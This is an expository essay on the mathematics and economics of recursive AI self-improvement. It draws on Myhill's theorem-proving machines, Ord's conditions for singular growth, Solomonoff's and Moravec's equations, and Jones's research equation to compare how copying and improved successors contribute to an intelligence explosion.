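Let M₀ be a machine that lists the theorems following from the standard axioms of arithmetic. It builds M₁, which has the same axioms plus one more, the statement that M₀'s axioms are consistent. Assuming M₀'s axioms are all true, the new one is true too. M₁ can then prove everything M₀ can, as well as a statement M₀ can never prove. M₁ builds M₂ by adding the statement that M₁'s axioms are consistent, and the sequence continues this way forever.

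No machine in the sequence copies itself, and each is better than its parent by a definite standard. This refutes the general claim that a machine can never build anything better than itself, but it does not show that these machines would be unable to copy themselves. M₀ and M₁ differ very little, so a machine that can build M₁ could almost certainly be adapted to build another M₀.

However, the sequence is a poor model of an intelligence explosion. Myhill's machines get better at proving theorems but no better at designing machines. In Chalmers's terms, each generation increases an ability without increasing the capacity to raise it further. M₅₀ adds one axiom by the same recipe as M₀ did, so progress never speeds up. Whoever wrote the recipe did all the design work before the first machine started.

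A machine with M₀'s recipe could simulate all of M₀'s descendants and list their theorems as its own without building any of them, so one might object that M₀ contains the whole sequence from the beginning. But Gödel's theorem also applies to this larger machine. It cannot prove that its combined axioms are consistent, so one more axiom would improve it too.

### Whether improvement requires self-simulation

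Zhang and colleagues hold that lasting self-improvement depends on introspection. They replace the self-reproduction of von Neumann's machine with self-simulation, reasoning that software has no body to assemble.

Kleene's theorem makes it possible to construct a program that can simulate itself. The program recovers its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores what happens and outputs a modified text. The computer then runs the modified text, and the cycle repeats. The step limit is necessary because a simulated program might otherwise run forever and never receive a score.

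Their first main theorem is that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. This is less powerful than it sounds, because in the proof the program works through all possible texts in order of length and accepts every one until it reaches the target. The list would include a superintelligent program if one exists, along with every useless program of the same length. For a target only 1,000 bits long, the search could take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits.

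The second theorem concerns a property called complete directed self-modification. A system has this property if, for any part of its code and any new content, it can work out and make the replacement without altering the rest or losing the ability to make further changes. According to the theorem, such a system must contain a description of itself and machinery that expands the description, as long as nobody supplies its code from outside. The core of the proof is the case of an empty change, one that alters nothing. To make this change, the system must output its entire code, which it can't do without some way of recovering that code.

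A program that can output its entire code can copy itself to any computer on which it can store and run that code. Complete self-modification therefore brings self-copying with it, given access to hardware, even if copying does nothing to drive the improvement. Less demanding kinds of self-modification don't imply self-copying. Nor does a program that can copy itself have to be able to modify itself, since a quine outputs its own code without changing it.

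The theorem gives less support to the claim about self-simulation. No system can meet the definition taken literally, because a program that overwrites its editing machinery with gibberish can't go on editing. If the definition covers only changes that leave the machinery intact, a very simple program could meet it by storing a description of itself and making whatever permitted change someone requested, without predicting its effects. So complete self-modification requires a self-description, but the proof doesn't establish that the system must also simulate itself and judge the result. That remains a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues also call it.

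The argument from the empty change doesn't apply to a system that builds a separate successor, because the system never has to output its own code. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that a single step with a fixed output can install any program. The simplest example is a program that consists of the command "print" and the text of a better program. It produces the better program without containing a description of itself.

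That program doesn't count as a real builder, since someone else must have written the better text. A real builder has to work out the improvements itself. To do this, it needs to know about designs and training methods, and it needs some way to tell whether a successor is better. It could give the successor and itself the same tasks and compare the scores, without examining how either one works internally.

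Self-knowledge could still be useful. A builder that knows it tends to lose track of long calculations knows what to fix in the next system. But it could also learn of this weakness from its test results, or from engineers who have studied its mistakes. A faithful simulation of itself would be another source, probably a good one, and a builder without one might need more trials.

The theorem also applies only when nobody supplies the system's code. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system needs no internal self-description if an operator gives it its own weights, but they say the improvement is then not autonomous. An AI company can easily supply the weights, and an intelligence explosion does not require autonomy in this strict sense. If people supplied the weights and AI systems did the research, capability could still rise as fast as the research allowed.

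### Claims that it is impossible

Several people have used results from logic and computer science to argue that a machine can't build a better one, or can't keep doing so for long. The results are sound, but they rule out something narrower than an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2012 that no Turing machine can make a machine of a higher class. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, but it can never solve some problems in general. The best known is deciding, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine that could solve this problem would belong to a higher class. If a Turing machine could write the program for such a machine, it could also run that program and solve the problem itself, which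 is impossible.

This would stop Good's argument if each better machine had to belong to a higher class than the last, but machines in the same class can differ greatly in ability. A chess program from 1980 and a modern one that beats every human player both run on ordinary computers. Chalmers's AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and an ordinary computer could achieve that unless people can do things that no computer can.

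Bringsjord has argued elsewhere that human minds surpass Turing machines. If he is right, an ordinary computer could never fully match human intelligence, so the argument has a problem even before the step from one machine to a better one. Computers might still match and surpass people at designing AI systems, however, and Chalmers's more general version of the argument needs only some such ability.

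The impossibility also concerns what a machine can compute, which isn't quite the same as what it can assemble. The controller of a factory robot can assemble a computer much more powerful than itself by following a fixed list of movements. There is no good evidence that physics allows machines that compute things no Turing machine can, but if it does, an ordinary computer might be able to direct the assembly of one from suitable parts.

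A different objection uses Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that no procedure can always tell whether a modified program is better than the original, so an AI couldn't be certain about every candidate successor.

But a builder can restrict itself to changes it knows how to check, rather than judge every possible program. Programmers do this when they prove that a particular sorting program works, although no method could settle the question for all programs. A builder can also test a candidate for a limited time, as Zhang and colleagues' own construction does, and accept some risk of error. Rice's theorem means that a builder will miss some good successors or accept some bad ones, but it doesn't limit how good the successors can be. Requiring a proof that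 each successor is trustworthy raises further difficulties, but these are also about certainty.

The most interesting of these objections concerns information. Consider a closed program, one that receives no input and makes no random choices. It writes a successor, which writes another, and so on. Suppose that the shortest possible description of the first program is K bits long. To describe the successor in generation n, it is enough to give the first program, the number n and a short instruction to run the chain for n generations. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the shortest description of that successor is at most roughly

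K + log₂ n

plus a small amount for the instruction and for marking where the number ends. After a million generations, the successor can contain only about 20 bits more than the first program. After a billion it is about 30. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Matthew Mahoney for a logarithmic limit of this kind on programs that improve themselves.

The length of a program's shortest description is a bad measure of its capability. If being more capable meant having a longer shortest description, a gain of only twenty bits would nearly defeat the argument, since that is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation fits on a page, but it is useless because it would not finish its first move before the sun burned out. A program that plays almost as well in one second is far more capable in practice. A closed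 chain of programs could in principle get from the slow one to the fast one by using a lot of computation, with hardly any increase in the length of the shortest description.

Myhill's machines are a clearer counterexample. The recipe and the number n are enough to describe the nth machine in the sequence, so the shortest description grows no faster than the limit allows. Yet each machine proves something its parent can't. Conversely, adding a million random digits to the end of a program would make its shortest description much longer without making the program better. Von Neumann's first definition of complication, by what a thing can do, is therefore more useful.

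Some abilities are subject to the limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a set of true axioms can't be used to show, for any particular string of digits, that its shortest description is much longer than the description of the axioms. Myhill's machines would make almost no progress on such theorems, however many generations passed. Those theorems matter to few people. A more practical limit is that no amount of calculation in a closed system will reveal facts the system had no information about, such as a patient's blood type or the contents of an unread letter.

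Actual AI systems are open to outside information. They train on enormous amounts of text and images, and they can use experimental results and user reactions, all of which can add information that no earlier program contained. Natural selection also adds information, since the organisms that survive carry information about their environment. The bound of K + log₂ n does not hold for open systems, so the question becomes how quickly useful information comes in. An AI can calculate a good deal about whether a new chip design will overheat, but it may eventually have to wait for someone to build and test the chip.

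## Explosive growth in a line of single successors

In the simplest chain of improvement without copying, only one machine runs at a time. The first machine builds a second and then shuts down, the second builds a third, and so on. If growth in such a line can be explosive, then an explosion does not mathematically require copying, though copying may still matter in practice.

### Rounds and waits

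Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes chains like this with two lists of numbers. The first gives capability, which is A₀ for the first machine and Aₙ after n rounds. The second gives the generation times, with Tₙ for the length of the nth round. Two equations link them:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Here f(Aₙ) is the gain that a machine of capability Aₙ achieves in its successor, and tₙ is the date when round n ends. Capability stays the same between these dates, so its graph looks like a staircase.

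Most earlier models used smooth equations, in which capability rises continuously at a rate that depends on its current level. Ord compares smooth and stepwise growth using the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Listeners hardly notice such short steps, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough. A round of AI development can take months or years, which makes the steps much harder to ignore.

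*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives its smooth equation from a round-by-round one by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. Such an equation therefore assumes that rounds can be arbitrarily short.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

Suppose each machine adds the square of its capability, so f(A) = A², and the first machine has a capability of 1. In the smooth version, capability reaches 2 after half a year and 10 after nine-tenths of a year, and becomes infinite at the end of the year. In the stepwise version with one-year rounds, the line has completed one round by then, and capability is 2. Over the next four years it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is super-exponential, but capability is finite on every date.

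Larger gains would not change that. Ten rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite. The same is true if the rounds vary in length but never fall below some minimum. If the minimum is one day, at most about 3,650 rounds fit into ten years.

Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double at its current rate of growth. In the example, capability doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and rises 7-fold in the third and 43-fold in the fourth. The corresponding doubling times are about 12, 8, 4 and 2 months. They approach zero even though every round still takes a year, so anyone who tracked only the doubling times might predict a singularity that could never happen.

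### Ord's theorem

Ord proves that growth in this model is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability rises without bound.

The first condition is necessary because, if the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds come before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite. The second condition is necessary because a line that never gets above some ceiling never passes the levels beyond it.

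Suppose that both conditions hold, and let L be the total of all the generation times. Since capability rises without bound, it passes any given finite level in some round. Every round ends before L, so capability passes every finite level before L, which means that growth is singular.

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many stages. The waits can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. For example, waits of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have no finite total, although it takes more than 12,000 of them to add up to ten years. If the nth wait is instead 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite, at about 100 years.

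Even very large gains can't make growth singular if the waits between rounds shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of A, but growth is not singular because the nth wait is 1/n. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability, but the nth wait is 1/n^1.01, so growth is singular.

A singular line can still be far behind a non-singular one for decades. If both lines start with a capability of 1, each completes its fourth round after a little over two years. The non-singular line's capability is then a 620-digit number, while the singular line's is about 3. After half a century, the singular line has reached only about 70. Growth without a singularity can also be disruptive at much lower speeds. Ord points out that if AI made research a steady ten times faster, the shape of the curve would stay the same, but each year would bring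 a decade's worth of progress.

### Halving the wait each time

In the standard example of singular growth, the waits get shorter because the machines get faster. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because of the work of researchers, and AI systems take over that work. Once their speed has doubled, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then three months. The waits add up to

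2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed doubles an unlimited number of times, so both of Ord's conditions hold and growth reaches a singularity at four years.

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. A machine that is merely faster produces the ideas its predecessor would have produced, only sooner. If each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years.

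Ord and Chalmers both trace the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own model had many copies of a machine rather than a line of single successors. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined people first building one machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in certain fields. Over the next ten years or so, they would build ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the world's computer scientists. He expected copying to be easy because a machine can rapidly transfer the contents of its memory to another.

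His equations describe how the community then grows:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

Here c is the size of the research community (humans and machines), x is computing power per dollar, and R is the rate of spending. The constant k is set so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Spending adds machines to the community, their research makes computing cheaper, and the same money then buys more machines.

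Both c and x start at 1, and c becomes infinite for any positive rate of spending. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, and about 21 years if it buys a hundredth, so cutting the budget by 90% only about doubles the wait. The version with waits of 2 years, 1 year and half a year keeps the acceleration but leaves out the duplicates and the budget.

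Solomonoff did not expect his equations to hold all the way to infinity, but he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His prediction depended on computing continuing to get exponentially cheaper, which until then had required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares the infinities in growth models with those in theories of gravity, which only show where the theory stops applying.

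In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) investigated how much the machines have to speed up. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a fixed number of people produce the knowledge, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce it, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity. He considered the assumption too optimistic, since new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, but he found that much weaker assumptions also led to a singularity.

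In the line of single machines, the total wait can be finite even if speed does not double each time. Suppose the first wait is two years and the machine that works on round n is n² times as fast as the first. The waits in years are then 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ and so on, which add up to about 3.3. If the machine is only n times as fast, the waits are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, and their total grows without limit.

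Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used smooth equations to look more closely for the border between growth with and without a singularity. If x grows at the rate x × (1 + log x), it rises as an exponential of an exponential, but without a singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity. Ord found that the border for generation times has the same mathematical form. For a singularity, generation times have to shrink slightly faster than 1/(n log n), or than similar expressions with further logarithms.

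### A floor of one month

Suppose now that each round takes at least a month, however fast the machine is. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but instead takes a month, as does every later round.

| Round | Speed after the round | End of round without a floor (month) | End of round with a floor (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 |
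| 2 | 4× | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16× | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32× | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128× | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 256× | 47.81 | 49.5 |

Without the floor, speed passes every finite level before month 48. With the one-month floor, speed is 64 times the original in month 48 and doubles every month after that. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it multiplies speed by 4,096 each year. If the floor were a year instead, speed would only double annually.

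Ord thinks there is likely a floor on the generation time, because each way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time. He therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

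The return to exponential growth depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round adds the same amount instead, growth at the floor is linear. If the factor keeps rising, such as from 2 to 4 to 8, growth remains super-exponential despite the floor.

### When the gains shrink

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his illustration, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. A line of successors that starts at 100 would rise to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, but never reach 122. If each generation arrived faster, the line would level off sooner but at the same level.

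Gains can also shrink without producing a plateau. If the gain in each round is 10% divided by the round's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), capability eventually passes any given level. But it takes more than 600 rounds to double and more than 600,000 to double again. At one round a month, the first doubling would take over fifty years, so in practice the result would be little different from a plateau.

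According to Ord's theorem, even these gains would produce a singularity if each wait were half as long as the one before. That combination is unlikely, because the waits in the standard example halve only when speed doubles. Ord's two conditions are independent in the theorem, but they depend on each other whenever the machines' own abilities determine how long a round takes. If speed rises by the same amount each round, it grows without bound, but the waits have no finite total.

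### What the numbers measure

Intelligence has no agreed unit, unlike speed and time. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they could still disagree about what numbers to assign. Ord's example is the Elo rating of chess players, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, and both descriptions are equally correct.

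A change of scale can therefore turn super-exponential growth into slower growth. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can also defeat the argument for an intelligence explosion, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

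The result does change if one scale has an upper limit and the other does not. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. An infinite time horizon, like an infinite average time between failures, would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested. Ord notes that the system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency might not help much with work whose quality is hard to check automatically, because much recent training relies on answers that a computer can check.

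Generation time avoids these problems because it is an ordinary length of time. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on checkable tasks.

### Telling the regimes apart

In the example with a one-month floor, the two lines are identical until month 46.5, so even precise measurements up to that point couldn't show whether the floor exists. The problem is general, because both conditions of Ord's theorem concern the whole infinite series of rounds, and later rounds can make up for a stretch of weak growth or bring strong growth to a stop.

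Even if the type of equation were known, telling whether growth becomes infinite would require extremely accurate measurements. In one of Moravec's smooth equations, x starts at 1, grows at a rate of x^1.01, and becomes infinite at time 100. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential and x never becomes infinite. At time 1, the two curves reach 2.73 and 2.72, a difference far too small for any existing test of AI capability to detect.

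*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a period of acceleration could end. It divides the boost that AI gives to research by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements amplify one another while this ratio is above 1. If there is a limit to what a given approach can achieve and the boost stays bounded, the ratio eventually falls below 1 as capability nears the limit. In one simple case with the limit at 10, the ratio falls from 5 at a capability of 0 to 1 at 8 and ½ at 9. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and start the acceleration again.

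Ord still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion and decreasing returns as some evidence against one. He also recommends looking at how the returns are changing, and at how far and how fast the generation time could fall.

### How much a single machine can do

Neither of Ord's conditions involves the number of machines, and a line of single machines can satisfy both, so an explosion in this model does not require copying. Greater speed partly substitutes for greater numbers. A machine that runs 64 times as fast as the original can do at least as much work as 64 copies of it, and more if some tasks have to be done in sequence.

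Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to his essay, where he expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive. He reasoned that human scientists can share ideas only through narrow channels such as speech, whereas the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything in the others. He gave no measurements as evidence for this gain in productivity, and a large machine might have coordination problems of its own.

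The equations also make each machine's gain depend only on its capability. They leave out chips, data, money and human help, so each machine must be able to carry out the next round alone. It must also inherit its predecessor's knowledge of how to design machines, since the predecessor has been retired. A successor that was twice as fast but lacked this knowledge would end the line, and the model assumes that this never happens.

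The model also gives no reason to think that the first wait is two years. When each wait is half the one before, the total is always twice the first wait. If a lone machine needed a century to build its first successor, the singularity would be two centuries away. If a thousand copies cut every wait to a thousandth, it would be about 73 days away. The copies wouldn't change the type of growth, however, because dividing every wait by the same number cannot make an infinite total finite.

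A workforce that keeps growing can change the type of growth. In one of Moravec's smooth equations, the power of each computer rises in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge grows exponentially. When he let the number of computers rise in the same way, growth became singular, meaning that knowledge would reach infinity in a finite time. That result requires new knowledge to speed up research immediately. If every round of research took at least a month, an ever-growing workforce could make growth super-exponential but not singular.

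## More copies or better ones

A company with one AI system that can do research can soon run many copies of it. It can also have the system develop software that needs less computing power or works better. Both increase AI labour, but copying stops helping once the copies use all the available hardware.

### Copying a fixed design

Suppose the design never changes, so every copy is as fast and as good as the first. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour stops growing once every chip is in use, because another copy only slows the others down.

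Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many researchers' worth of work OpenAI's computers could supply. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the average per task gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the average could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as current systems.

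Copying could bring a sudden jump in labour, with no further growth until more hardware arrives. If the number of chips doubles every year, so does the number of copies. This growth is exponential, but its rate depends on how fast factories produce chips.

Machines could also build the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, as long as resources don't run short. The self-replicating machines in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) are an example. Growth by copying alone could be fast, but it would still be exponential. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, doubling their number more than doubles their output, and the growth rate rises.

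### The case for copyable minds

Some writers expect copying to transform the world even if no copy is cleverer than the original. In his blog post *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a machine that instantly duplicates people. He expected explosive economic growth to follow, because more people would have more ideas, better ideas would create more resources, and those resources would support more people.

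Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy whose workers are copied brain emulations that think much as people do. Today it takes about twenty years to raise a worker, however quickly factories can make tools. Hanson thought the economy might double about every month if factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

The economist Michael Kremer found something similar in human history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts his 1993 study of a million years, over which growth sped up roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. In his equations, a larger population invents more and better technology feeds a larger population, which produces singular growth. The pattern stopped holding in modern times, when richer societies began having fewer children. Karnofsky's duplicator would restore it, because its owners could turn wealth directly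 into more workers.

In all three cases, something besides the number of minds improves. Kremer's farmers get better crops, and the emulations get cheaper computers to run on. If the copies never invented anything, their number would grow only as fast as existing factories could build hardware. The case for copying is therefore strongest as a claim that the minds themselves can stay the same while the technology around them improves.

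### Jones's research equation

Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The other two symbols describe different kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is normally at most 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

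The exponent β (beta) measures fishing out, the tendency for ideas to get harder to find after people have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves when technology quadruples.

A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. If their number grows by a steady percentage n, technology eventually grows at λn/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, technology eventually grows 2.4% a year if the number of researchers grows 2% a year. Jones thought that a growing population had allowed technology to keep rising exponentially even though ideas were getting harder to find.

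The equation also shows the effect of a single round of copying. Suppose a field such as battery research suddenly gets a thousand times as many researchers, and better batteries don't add researchers or make them more capable. With the same λ and β, progress becomes about 63 times as fast. The growth rate then declines, but it doesn't return to its old level until the technology has improved about 4,000-fold. Copying could therefore cause an enormous burst of progress without self-reinforcing acceleration.

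### When better software supplies more researchers

The result changes if the researchers are AI systems and their research makes AI software more efficient. Let C be the amount of compute and let A measure how much research labour the software gets from each unit of it. Total AI labour is then

L = C·A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises with A and growth is singular. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is less than β, growth slows down. As with other smooth equations, a minimum generation time would rule out the singularity.

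In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson investigated whether this condition holds. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and estimated how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. This number, r, is λ/β in Jones's equation, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient. The same chips then supply four times as much labour, which can double the total again in less time.

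*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their estimates, which range from 1 to 4. Forethought cites a later estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

Chan and colleagues used estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty ranges for two of the areas extend below 1. Averaging the central estimates across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

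That value of λ is suspiciously high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. One possible reason is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more compute. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that this could make r look too large. Even if r is right, the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r but λ = 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

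The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues discuss are also hard to apply to copying, because they measure the computing resources needed to train a model, while the number of copies that fit on a set of chips depends on the resources needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research effort reduces both equally.

### One equation for numbers and quality

Chan and colleagues use the same equation for two kinds of progress. In one, software needs less compute to run, so the same chips support more automated researchers. In the other, training becomes more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable system. The equation is identical in the second case if A measures training efficiency and the more capable system's labour rises in proportion to A. The condition λ > β therefore does not distinguish an explosion that comes from more copies from one that comes from better successors.

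They call the assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable". A vast number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius, in which case a gain in capability could be worth much more than the equation implies. It could also be worth less, if the gain were in skills that AI research rarely uses.

Ord remarks that when A measures only efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because no individual system has to become more intelligent. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence gains. A labour explosion would still be an intelligence explosion in the broad sense if the larger workforce could build more capable machines, as a group of human-level researchers might.

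### When hardware grows too

If the software loop is too weak by itself, growth in hardware might compensate. For example, if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, growth slows down on fixed chips. But suppose the research also leads to more hardware, so that compute doubles whenever software efficiency rises fourfold. Labour is then proportional to A^1.5, and the exponent in Jones's equation rises from 0.9 to 1.1, which is enough for singular growth. In this case, singular growth depends on the extra copies that run on the new hardware.

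In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such effects across an economy. Research in one sector can make research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

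In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent it, as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept the argument in principle, but add that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

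Forethought also thinks acceleration becomes more likely as the loop includes more of the economy. It puts the probability of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots also produce the chips. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. The wider loops are slower, because training a leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

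### Copies or speed

If a system needs half as much computation for the same work, an operator might use the savings to run two instances instead of one, or try to run one instance twice as fast. An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice could matter.

Let δ and C both be 1, let A start at 1, and let β be 0.5. In the first case, labour stays at 1 because the gains never reach the researchers. In the second, the gains go into copies, so labour equals A. The copies partly duplicate each other's work, so λ is 0.6. In the third, the gains make a single agent faster. Here λ is 1, because an agent that runs twice as fast can do the same work in the same order in half the time. The three equations are:

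- fixed labour: dA/dt = A^0.5
- more copies: dA/dt = A^1.1
- one faster agent: dA/dt = A^1.5

| Level of A | Time with fixed labour | Time with more copies | Time with one faster agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 18 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| Beyond every finite level | Never | 10 | 2 |

Both ways of using the gains lead to a singularity, but the faster agent gets there in a fifth of the time. If the copies interfered with each other slightly more, so that λ was 0.4, they would take until time 5.8 to reach 100 and would never produce a singularity. The faster agent's result would not change.

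A ban on copies therefore would not necessarily break the loop. If a developer could put all its efficiency gains into the speed of one agent, a ban might even increase growth in this model, although the developer would presumably have chosen speed without a ban. A ban would slow growth more if speed soon reached a limit and only copies could use the remaining gains.

### Limits on serial speed

The third case assumes that all the gains can go into speed, which real hardware may not allow. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips must move large amounts of data as well as do arithmetic. More efficient arithmetic may let the chips serve more instances at once without making any single instance much faster. Chan and colleagues mention the speed of physical hardware as one reason research cannot actually accelerate to infinity.

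A faster agent also has to wait for things that it cannot speed up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer design called Amdahl's law to scientific work. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Making 40% of a project 90 times as fast makes the whole project only about 65% faster. If an agent's thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments take up the rest, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast.

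Speed then no longer has the full returns that λ = 1 implies. In the same project, doubling the speed of thought from 100 to 200 times the original shortens the remaining time by only about 4%. But the fraction f could change, because a faster agent might find ways to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments. Duraisamy calls his own use of the law simplistic.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason to expect large gains anyway. It compares a present-day AI company with an imaginary one that has fewer researchers and much less time but the same total compute. Anyone who expects the imaginary company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of very fast automated researchers to make much more. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress would slow dramatically if there were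 ten times fewer researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower.

The comparison is a useful check on the view that only compute matters, but speeding up thinking may help less than slowing it down by the same factor hurts. If thinking takes up 90% of a project, thinking at a tenth of the speed makes the project about 9 times as long, while thinking ten times as fast only cuts it to about a fifth of its original length.

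### How many researchers can work at once

Copies have a different weakness. Jones's equation allows for duplicated work, but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers.

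His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify a possible improvement, implement it and test it, probably several times. A project can use only so much research labour at any given time, though better tools could raise that limit. A good enough simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

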